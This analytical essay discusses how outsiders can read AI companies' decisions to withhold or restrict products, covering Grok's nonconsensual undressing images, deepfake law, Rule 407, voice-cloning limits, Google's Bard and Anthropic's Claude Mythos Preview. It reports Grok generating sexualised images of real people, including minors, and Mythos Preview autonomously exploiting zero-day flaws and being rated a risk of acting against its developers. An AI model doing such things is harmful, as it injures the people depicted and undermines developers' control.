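Governments responded within days. On January 6, Britain's top technology official demanded urgent action (Fortune, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). The UK communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission opened one later that month. In the US, three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

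X restricted the feature in stages. Around January 8, it limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, which reduced the number of images but led critics to accuse it of charging for abuse. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes two further measures that X announced on January 14. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X would also stop users generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW.

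The block by country is about as clear a case of legal caution as an outsider could find, because X tied it to the law. Musk also said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any country or state. A British user who found the feature blocked therefore had no reason to conclude that xAI considered the pictures harmful.

The worldwide block on editing is harder to interpret, because it also covered places where such edits may have been lawful. Concern for the victims could explain it, but so could the threat of losing access to app stores, since X would have lost users everywhere. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not initially extend to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. This is some evidence against concern for the victims. A company worried about them might have started with public posts, which do more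 damage, but it would have had reason to restrict private use soon afterwards.

xAI said it would apply the block by country in the app as well, yet Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make such images there after the announcement. In June, Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, reported new research showing that users could still get fake nudes from Grok. Outsiders should test a restriction before drawing any conclusion from it, since a company may have announced more than it put into effect.

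Nearly a year later, the main European cases remained open. Ofcom, the UK regulator, narrowed its investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by December 3, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Hutchinson's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026) describes lawsuits by plaintiffs who allege that Grok made naked images from photographs taken when they were children. xAI also sued a user over such images in July, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

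### The laws on sexual deepfakes now in force

An outsider comparing countries needs to know what each one prohibits and since when. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, video or recording of a real person.

**United States.** The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not ban the tools that make them. Federal law on child sexual abuse material is stricter and also covers making and possessing altered images of real children. Most states have their own laws on sexual deepfakes.

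**United Kingdom.** In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Creating one of an adult, or asking someone else to, became a crime in February 2026. Under the Online Safety Act, platforms throughout the UK must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place to stop such images from spreading.

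The European Union's ban under the AI Act took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic AI-made images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). A separate directive gives member countries until June 2027 to criminalize producing and spreading such deepfakes.

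The EU ban now requires companies to stop their image generators from undressing real people, so outsiders can infer much less from a block in Europe about how dangerous a company thinks the capability is. Blocking it in countries without such a law is still the company's choice.

The ban leaves companies some discretion. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), a company can still offer an image generator if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. If a company withdraws a general-purpose photo editor from Europe entirely while its rivals keep selling theirs, it may doubt that its safeguards work. Pictures of people in bikinis may also fall outside the ban, since they need not show intimate parts or sexual activity. A company that blocks them in Europe is either avoiding legal risk or acting on its own concerns.

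### Why US courts limit what a precaution can prove

Courts have long dealt with people treating precautions as admissions of fault. Suppose a factory worker falls down a dark staircase and the owner installs a light the next day. The worker's lawyer would like to tell the jury that the owner, by installing the light, effectively admitted the staircase was dangerous.

If someone takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars the other side from using that measure to prove negligence, other blameworthy conduct, a defect in a product or the need for a warning.

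One reason is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because careful people also make changes after a pure accident. The committee quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The other reason, which the committee considered more important, is that people might put off making things safer if their repairs would count against them in court.

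The rule still lets a court admit the repair for another purpose, such as showing that the owner controlled the staircase, or that a light was feasible if the owner disputes it. Many federal courts also admit a company's internal investigation of an accident, because they don't regard an analysis as a safety measure in itself. Since 1997, the text has explicitly limited the rule to measures taken after the injury in the case.

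These limits would matter in a federal lawsuit over Grok. Someone whose picture Grok altered on January 3 could not use X's January 14 block to prove that the feature was defective, but could cite the block if xAI argued that one was impossible. Someone harmed in March would not face this bar, because the block came before the injury. Their lawyer could try to use it as evidence that xAI knew about the danger and could have extended the protection to the app.

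Rule 407 doesn't protect a company that withholds a product from the start, because no injury has yet occurred. If the company blocks a feature in Britain and sells it in the United States, an injured American could offer the British block as evidence that the company knew of the risk. A judge might exclude that evidence on other grounds, such as the risk of confusing the jury about which country's law applied.

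### What happens when outsiders treat precautions as confessions

Rule 407 doesn't apply to journalists, customers or investors, who can interpret a withheld feature however they like, but their interpretation affects what companies do next.

Suppose a company can add a block for $1 million and expects it to prevent $3 million in damages. It also expects the press to treat any announcement of the block as an admission that its product is dangerous, which would cost it $4 million in lost business. An announced block would therefore cost $5 million, more than the damages it prevents. The company will add the block quietly if it can, and outsiders won't have it as evidence. If users would be sure to notice the block, the company will leave the product as it is.

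Not everyone accepts that companies respond this way. In 1974, California's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to claims of strict liability, in which the victim of a defective product need not prove negligence. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. The same argument applies to an AI company whose product is hurting thousands of people, because further harm will probably hurt the company more than a bad headline. The argument is weaker for an unreleased product, because the company can drop the project silently and lose nothing.

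Companies can also avoid writing down their reasons. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who handle data breaches and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from producing written reports or recommendations, because a court might later order the company to hand them over. This makes it harder for the companies to learn from the breach. An AI company that expects outsiders to treat every recorded worry as an admission has a similar reason not to record its release discussions, although laws that require safety disclosures give it a reason to do so.

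Even a legal duty to assess risks may not produce a useful record. The EU requires X to report each year on the risks its service creates, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it was part of X's service or closely tied to it. X may have interpreted its duty narrowly, so the omission doesn't show that it was trying to avoid creating evidence. But outsiders can't conclude from the omission that X looked for danger from Grok and found little.

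Outsiders can reduce companies' incentive to hide precautions by describing those precautions accurately. A reporter could write that X stopped Grok's account from undressing people in photographs two weeks after the surge began and two days after the UK opened an investigation. This wording gives readers the evidence they need to judge X's motives without calling the block an admission.

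## Voice cloning: telling a risk judgment from what a company has to lose

Two companies can have equally good voice-cloning tools, face the same laws and agree about the danger, yet make opposite decisions about release because one has more to lose. After checking whether the product worked and what the law required, an outsider should therefore look at what the company sells, who it sells to, and how a release could help or damage its existing business or reputation.

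By 2024, several start-ups were selling voice cloning to the public, while OpenAI and Microsoft offered it only to customers they had approved. The two large companies may have seen more danger, but they also had much bigger businesses to protect.

### Why the same scandal costs some companies more

Suppose a start-up and a large company have each built a voice-cloning tool, and each expects a net gain of $10 million from selling it. If swindlers adopt the tool, they will do $600 million of harm to other people, which both companies count at one-tenth weight, or $60 million. The start-up is worth $20 million and sells nothing else, so it can't lose more than that. The large company has other businesses worth $50 billion and expects a scandal to cost it 1% of their value, or $500 million. Their release thresholds are:

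- start-up: 10 / (20 + 60) = 12.5%
- large company: 10 / (500 + 60) = 1.8%

If both companies put the probability of harm at 5%, the start-up sells its tool and the large company withholds its own.

In the earlier example of a small and a large company, the large one had the higher threshold because it had more customers to sell to. The same could happen here if the large company expected a net gain of $50 million, because its threshold would rise to 8.9% and it would release too. A company's size alone therefore doesn't determine whether it releases.

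A company that fears a scandal over voice cloning must think misuse is at least possible, so its decision is still some evidence of what it believes. But the large company's decision shows only that it puts the probability above 1.8%. Other scandals can happen without anyone being hurt, such as when a chatbot embarrasses its maker with a silly answer.

### Why a company may not want the customers

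A company that sells to businesses may skip a consumer feature simply because the feature would lose money. Suppose a consumer version of a speech company's voice-cloning tool would attract 100,000 users at $20 a year, or $2 million, but would cost $3 million a year to run and support. The company would lose $1 million a year even if nobody misused the tool, so outsiders can infer nothing about risk from its decision not to release it.

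Outsiders can look for this motive in how the company sells its other products. If it has no apps for the public and negotiates every contract through a sales team, it probably isn't set up to serve consumers.

Restricted access is harder to interpret, because a company can use the same application form to screen out both criminals and unprofitable customers. Microsoft, for example, offers some custom voice features only to customers who work directly with its account teams. Those teams can ask what a customer plans to do with a cloned voice, but their main job is to look after valuable accounts.

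### What OpenAI withheld and what it kept selling

OpenAI's Voice Engine model can copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI was already selling speech made with it, though many people remember it as a product the company considered too risky to release.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could have a voice copied |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Built Voice Engine | OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Used it for ChatGPT's voice mode | OpenAI |
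| November 2023 | Sold developers speech in six preset voices | OpenAI |
| Late 2023 | Began private tests of custom voices | A few partners |
| March 2024 | Announced custom voices to the public | About 10 developers |
| May 2025 | Continued the tests | A short list of partners |
| December 2025 | Widened access to custom voices on newer models | Customers it considered eligible |

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that professional actors recorded a 15-second sample for each of the six preset voices. The model needs no retraining to imitate a new speaker, so OpenAI made these voices in much the same way a customer would have copied someone else's. Willison (2024), who had built a tool with the preset voices, was surprised to learn this.

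The model worked well enough to sell, so a lack of capability can't explain OpenAI's decision. One partner, a medical institute, had used the model to restore a young patient's voice from a video recorded for a school project. OpenAI withheld only the option for customers to choose whose voice to copy.

### Why OpenAI kept custom voices to a few partners

In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on March 29, 2024, OpenAI wrote that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, "which are especially top of mind in an election year". It thought any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Its partners had to obtain each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not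 let individual users create their own voices.

Voice cloning posed a real danger to elections. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) describes calls that thousands of voters received in a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary that year. The political consultant behind the calls later received a $6 million fine, according to NBC Miami. The election increased both the possible harm to other people and what OpenAI could lose. A similar call made with Voice Engine would have harmed voters, and it would also have embarrassed a company that had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the previous summer.

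BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) summarizes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI planned a trial giving custom voices to 100 developers on March 7 and had already set prices. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI cut the trial to about 10 developers after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. Both versions were restricted trials, so OpenAI did not cancel a public launch that month.

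The prices show that OpenAI had some commercial interest in custom voices. The feedback may have convinced it that the tool was more dangerous than it had thought, or that a bigger trial would cause political trouble. Outsiders who haven't seen the feedback can't tell which. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because custom voices were a minor addition to a business built on ChatGPT. Its restraint is therefore only weak evidence that it thought they were very dangerous.

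OpenAI's behavior after the election is more informative. If it had mainly feared an election scandal, it could have widened access soon after November 2024, but BGR found the tool still limited to a few partners in May 2025. Suppose there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would have widened access by then if the election had been its main concern, and a 20% chance if it had a lasting worry about impersonation. The continued delay is then twice as likely under the lasting worry (80% against 40%), which would raise a 50% belief in that explanation to 67%.

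Voice Engine might also have stayed in testing because newer technology had overtaken it. In June 2024, OpenAI was already preparing spoken output from GPT-4o, which allowed interactions that Voice Engine could not. But OpenAI limited GPT-4o to preset voices too, and described this as consistent with its cautious approach to Voice Engine. Losing interest in an old model would not explain putting the same restriction on the new one.

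### OpenAI's custom voices in late 2026

OpenAI now sells voice copying to some organizations. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced broader access for companies that wanted to speak to customers in their own "brand voice". OpenAI limited the feature to eligible customers, citing safe use, and told others to contact its sales team.

That restriction was still in place in October 2026. Under OpenAI's developer guide, an approved customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent phrase, along with a sample of the same person's voice. The service rejects the recordings if the speakers don't match, and an organization can create at most 20 voices this way. The consent recording broadly meets one of the two conditions OpenAI set in March 2024, although someone could try to fake the phrase with another company's cloning tool. The guide doesn't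 mention a no-go list.

OpenAI restricts who can create a voice from a recording, but any developer can create one from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. Both features let a business give its AI assistant a distinctive voice, so lack of interest in small customers doesn't explain the restriction. The most important difference is that a recording lets the customer copy a real person.

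OpenAI is therefore probably worried about impersonation. But copying a real person's voice without consent can harm that person, lead to lawsuits and damage OpenAI's reputation, and the comparison can't show which of these worries the company most.

### What the sellers required of their users

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, examined voice-cloning tools from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings, as someone might do without the speaker's knowledge. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps to prevent cloning without the speaker's knowledge.

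At ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, the researchers only had to tick a box or otherwise state that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Descript required them to record themselves reading a consent statement, but they could easily get around this requirement. Resemble AI's protections were also better than a tick box, but not foolproof. NBC Miami counted five tools with easily bypassed safeguards, which is a different count from the four that had no technical check of consent.

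As Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out, the study was small, relied partly on what companies said about themselves, and got no reply from some of them. It also covered only companies that already sold voice cloning, so it can't show how often companies built such a tool but didn't release it.

Market position explains the results only loosely. ElevenLabs specialized in synthetic speech, so a stricter check could have driven away customers for its main product. Descript sold audio-editing software and had a wider business to protect, which could explain its stronger check. But Speechify also had a wider business, in software that reads text aloud, and it only asked users to tick a box. With six companies, an outsider can't tell whether the checks differed because of what each company sold or because of what its managers believed or cared about.

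Speechify's weak checks may have lasted. The Consumer Federation of America alleged in *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (July 2026) that one user could clone dozens of voices without the company stepping in. The group was filing a complaint, so it had reason to present the evidence forcefully.

Some large companies sell voice cloning too. xAI lets customers make a custom voice from a clip of up to two minutes. In June 2026, it offered this only in the United States and excluded Illinois, according to a copy of its documentation from Tech Dev Notes (2026). Illinois lets people sue companies that collect voiceprints without permission, so the exclusion looks like legal caution. xAI sold the feature in the other states after the scandal over Grok's images, which shows that a well-known company doesn't always put its reputation first.

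### Why Microsoft's decisions differed from product to product

Microsoft has withheld one voice model, withdrawn another and sold several more. An outsider who knew about only one of these models could easily misjudge the company's view of voice cloning.

| Product | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Neural Voice, 2021 | Creates a voice from an actor's recordings | Approved customers |
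| Personal Voice, May 2024 | Lets an app's users create copies of their own voices | Microsoft customers who build such apps |
| VALL-E 2 | Copies a voice from a few seconds of audio | Microsoft's researchers |
| VibeVoice-TTS, August 2025 | Generates up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers | Anyone, until Microsoft removed the code |
| VibeVoice-Realtime, December 2025 | Speaks in preset voices | Anyone |
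| MAI-Voice-2, June 2026 | Copies a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio | Customers who apply for the copying feature |

Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and says the company has no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. It reports that the model matched human speech on two standard sets of recordings, and warns that people could use it to impersonate someone or fool a voice-based identity check. Microsoft's decision could be read as a judgment that voice cloning is too dangerous to sell.

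But Microsoft was selling voice cloning in other products. Li (2025), in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*, dates the general release of Personal Voice to May 2024. In June 2026, Microsoft offered approved customers voice copies that *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (Microsoft AI, 2026) described as indistinguishable from recordings of the same speaker. Microsoft evidently thought it could manage the danger by checking consent and choosing its customers. Its decision to keep VALL-E 2 as research may also have depended on which team built it and whether Microsoft needed another speech product.

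Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS for anyone to download on August 25, 2025, and removed the code 11 days later. Microsoft explains in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It doesn't describe those uses, but a company that changes its mind after discovering misuse has at least learned something new about the danger. In December, it released a smaller model limited to preset voices, and in an earlier version of its notice it gave deepfakes as one reason for the limit.

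Removing the code probably prevented little harm. Other programmers had put a backup online, and Microsoft's page still links to the trained weights of one version. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* also shows that rivals anyone can download, such as CosyVoice2 and MaskGCT, score higher than the December model at matching a speaker's voice. Microsoft may not have wanted to contribute to misuse, even if criminals had other tools. It also had a reputation to protect, and withdrawing the code reduced its association with the abuse whether or not the abuse stopped.

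### What each company knew about fraud

A company's decision reflects the evidence it had at the time. Voice-cloning fraud became easier to document between 2021 and 2025, so decisions from different years aren't fully comparable.

People had known since at least 2017 that voice cloning could deceive. Claburn, a reporter for The Register, recalls that the start-up Lyrebird published fake clips of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton that year. Descript later bought Lyrebird, so it almost certainly knew about the risk.

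Microsoft restricted Custom Neural Voice from its launch in 2021, well before the Biden robocall. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft reviewed each proposed use and compared the voice actor's spoken statement with the recordings the customer submitted. Microsoft must have based these rules mainly on what it expected to happen, so they are better evidence of early concern than restrictions added after a scandal would be. The rules also fit easily with a business that sold to large organizations.

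By March 2024, OpenAI had more evidence of the risks. Besides the robocall, there were reports of criminals imitating children in trouble to get money from their parents. A commentator for GZERO Media argued that OpenAI didn't need a limited trial to understand such risks. OpenAI didn't need one to know the danger existed, but a trial could still help it find out whether its safeguards worked.

Nobody knew how much of the fraud used cloned voices. Claburn cites US government figures for 2023, when people reported more than 850,000 impostor scams and losses of $2.7 billion. Cloned voices would have accounted for $27 million of those losses if their share was 1%, and $270 million if it was 10%. Two companies could therefore have read the same report carefully and still disagreed about the harm by a factor of ten.

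By 2025, the sellers could also have learned from their own users' behavior by checking whose voices people uploaded and investigating complaints, whereas a company that had withheld its tool had to rely on trials and outside reports. The sellers had clear public warning too. OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried six public tools on politicians' voices and concluded that such tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections". If a seller still asked users only to tick a box in March 2025, that choice was more revealing than the same choice at launch. The seller had either found little abuse, avoided looking for it or accepted it as part of doing business.

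### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Google's caution about chatbots in 2022 is a clearer example of a company protecting an existing business. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, Google had a chatbot called LaMDA but had not released it widely. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less, Gizmodo reported. The executives also said the technology wasn't ready for a broad release, so quality was part of the explanation.

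Google's position changed within weeks. By December 22, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) had relayed a New York Times report that Google saw ChatGPT as a threat to its search business. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google then said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI tools, and hurried to announce a chatbot called Bard. The announcement came in February 2023, and Bard opened to the public in March.

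Under the release rule, this could happen without any change in Google's view of its chatbot. Suppose Google expected a net gain of $100 million from a release and saw a 30% chance of errors embarrassing enough to cost it $2 billion. Leaving aside harm to other people, it would release the chatbot only if the chance of such errors was below 0.1 / 2, or 5%, so it withheld it. Suppose that after ChatGPT appeared, Google expected to lose $1 billion of search business if it didn't release its own chatbot. Releasing was then worth $1.1 billion, which raised the threshold to 55%, so Google would release the chatbot even though it still saw a 30% chance of those errors.

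Google's word "recalibrate" supports this explanation because it refers to how much risk the company would accept, not how much risk there was. Google also kept saying that its chatbot had faults. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) describes how Pichai emphasized them in a television interview in April 2023, weeks after the release.

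Google also tried to keep Bard's mistakes from damaging its main product, search, a concern that a start-up without a search engine would not have had. According to Fortune (2023), a manager told staff in March that "Bard is not search" and presented it as a creative companion, but he admitted that users would treat it like search anyway.

Executives later gave somewhat different accounts. In October 2025, Pichai said the chatbot still had many problems and had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product", according to NDTV. That standard depends on Google's market position as well as the chatbot's quality, since users might forgive a new company for errors they wouldn't accept from Google. Two months later, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search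 Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. He also blamed the company for investing too little. His account is less flattering to Google, which makes it a little more credible, but both men were recalling events from three years earlier.

Pichai also said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later even without ChatGPT. If so, the reversal was smaller than it looked, and Google moved quickly partly because the work was nearly finished.

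Millions of people had used ChatGPT, which made mistakes, and many kept using it. This gave Google some new evidence, but mainly about how users would react to errors, not about how often its own chatbot would make them. Google gave Bard to a group of testers before opening it to the public, and their experience may have been reassuring, but by then Google had already announced the product.

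## Models announced as too dangerous to release

When a company announces that a model is too dangerous to release, it also tells customers, investors and potential recruits that it can build a very powerful model. An outsider should therefore ask what the company gained from publicly holding the model back, after checking whether it worked, what the law required and what the company had to lose.

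This check applies only to decisions that a company publicized, so a company gets no credit for withholding a finished model without telling anyone.

### When holding back is a believable signal

A costly signal is an action that is credible because it would be too expensive for someone insincere. The economist Michael Spence explained the idea in 1973 using education. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. Suppose graduates earn $100,000 more over a career, and a degree costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort but costs a weaker student, who has to work much harder, $140,000. Only able students will find the degree worthwhile, so employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If it cost both students $60,000, both would get one, and employers couldn't use it to judge ability.

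A signal therefore has to cost more for those who don't mean it. Being expensive is not enough.

Suppose two AI companies have each built a powerful model. The worried company expects a release to lead to $80 million in losses, including the harm to other people that it cares about. The unworried company expects $10 million. What each company does depends on what it would earn from a release and what it would gain by withholding the model publicly:

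| Situation | Earnings from a release | Benefit of publicly withholding | Worried company | Unworried company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding makes the company look responsible | $100 million | $50 million | Withholds | Releases |
| Withholding also advertises a powerful model | $100 million | $120 million | Withholds | Withholds |
| The company has too few computers to serve many users | $30 million | $50 million | Withholds | Withholds |

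In the first row, the worried company would gain $20 million from a release and $50 million from withholding, so it withholds. The unworried company would make $90 million from a release, so it releases. An outsider who sees a company withhold its model can conclude that the company is worried.

In the other two rows, both companies withhold, so we can't tell them apart by that decision. Publicity adds to the benefit of withholding, and a company short of computers loses less by withholding because it couldn't have served many customers anyway. Critics have used both arguments against Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

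Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asks how hard a signal is to fake and what happens once companies know that others reward it. If journalists praise every withheld model as proof of responsibility, companies that aren't worried about their models also have more reason to withhold them.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It distinguished four kinds by how the sender pays:

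| Kind | How the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It suffers if it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | It pays at the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | It keeps paying in the future | Continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | It pays at the start but may recover the money | Investment in models whose workings people can understand |

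A public commitment is a weak signal if the company can easily rewrite it, as Anthropic's 2026 change to its policy on pausing illustrates. Reducible costs, such as investment in making models easier to understand, have a different weakness. These models may also sell better, so a company that cared only about sales might make the same investment.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version as too dangerous, then released the model in stages over the rest of the year. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Jack Clark made the public case for that decision and Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. Both later co-founded Anthropic, which made a similar announcement in 2026. Critics could see a marketing tactic that the two men learned at OpenAI, but the repetition is also consistent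 with a sincere fear of powerful models.

Anthropic withheld its first Claude model with less publicity. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in early 2023, when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

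CSET counted Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. CSET argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke.

Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by not releasing Claude first, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But only the loss Anthropic expected at the time counts as evidence of its concern, and that was probably much smaller, because in spring 2022 nobody had seen how many people would use a chatbot. A young company might also have struggled to run a popular public service.

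The delay is still fairly good evidence of concern, because Anthropic couldn't have counted on praise that came more than a year later. But the concern was mainly about speeding up AI progress, so an outsider who inferred that Anthropic thought Claude would hurt its users would have been wrong.

### How Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs of the model's abilities had worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour review first, to check that it wouldn't damage internal systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. In tests, the model independently found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers.

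On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. It gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix flaws in important software, and limited them to cybersecurity work. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

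Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this decision. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was very uncertain about this. It rated the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

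An outsider who had read only the framework would therefore have expected a release. Anthropic's stated worry was specifically that attackers could use the model to break into computers, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from the announcement that the company considered a catastrophe likely. No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, so its leaders had to weigh the danger themselves and were free to consider commercial benefits too.

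The 24-hour review is useful evidence because Anthropic held it six weeks before the announcement, when it had no public audience. But the review concerned damage the model might do inside the company, so it doesn't show how worried Anthropic was about criminals.

### What outside testers and users found

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

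Other users also found the model powerful. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The Financial Times reported that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

Anthropic had a stake in its own figures, but the Security Institute and Mozilla provide better evidence that the hacking ability was real. Willison, the programmer who had criticized Anthropic's browser agent, also thought the danger was credible and called giving trusted teams extra time "a reasonable trade-off". We can't tell from this evidence how much damage criminals would have done with the model, or whether fear of that damage was why Anthropic restricted its release.

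### Why defenders may need a head start

Landolt and colleagues show why a company worried about attacks could choose to give a dangerous model to some of the world's largest companies, even though this might look more like a sales strategy than a precaution.

The paper models a race between attackers and defenders over software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and build a way to exploit it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes success more likely. The AI company moves first by choosing how many weeks defenders will have the new model before attackers get it.

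If a step has a 25% chance of success each week, it takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps with the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gives these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers can exploit the flaw | Defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so both sides use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
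| Only defenders | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but on average attackers still finish first because they have fewer steps. If only defenders have it, they ship a patch an average of 1.5 weeks before attackers are ready, though either side can be first for a particular flaw. Defenders still need the extra time because users are assumed to take another nine weeks to install the patch everywhere. Attackers can also study a patch to work out what flaw it fixes.

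In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best head start was about 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two. The 24-week head start cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. When the researchers varied the estimates of what each AI model could do, some head start remained the best choice in 95% of 150 trials for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

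These estimates are rough. They come from five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers had to choose a figure for what a delay costs the AI company. The researchers also assumed that attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. A head start is worth much less if they can, as Commey's model of withholding illustrated.

The paper assumes that the AI company cares about defenders, so it can't be evidence that Anthropic cared about them. But it answers one objection to Anthropic's explanation by giving a good reason why a worried company would share a model with selected partners instead of keeping it from everyone.

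### Whether Anthropic had enough computers

Two days after the Mythos announcement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) described an OpenAI memo to some of its investors. In the memo, OpenAI portrayed Anthropic as short of computing capacity, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI estimated its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. It argued that "compute is now a product constraint" (quoted in Futurism's *Bragging Rights*).

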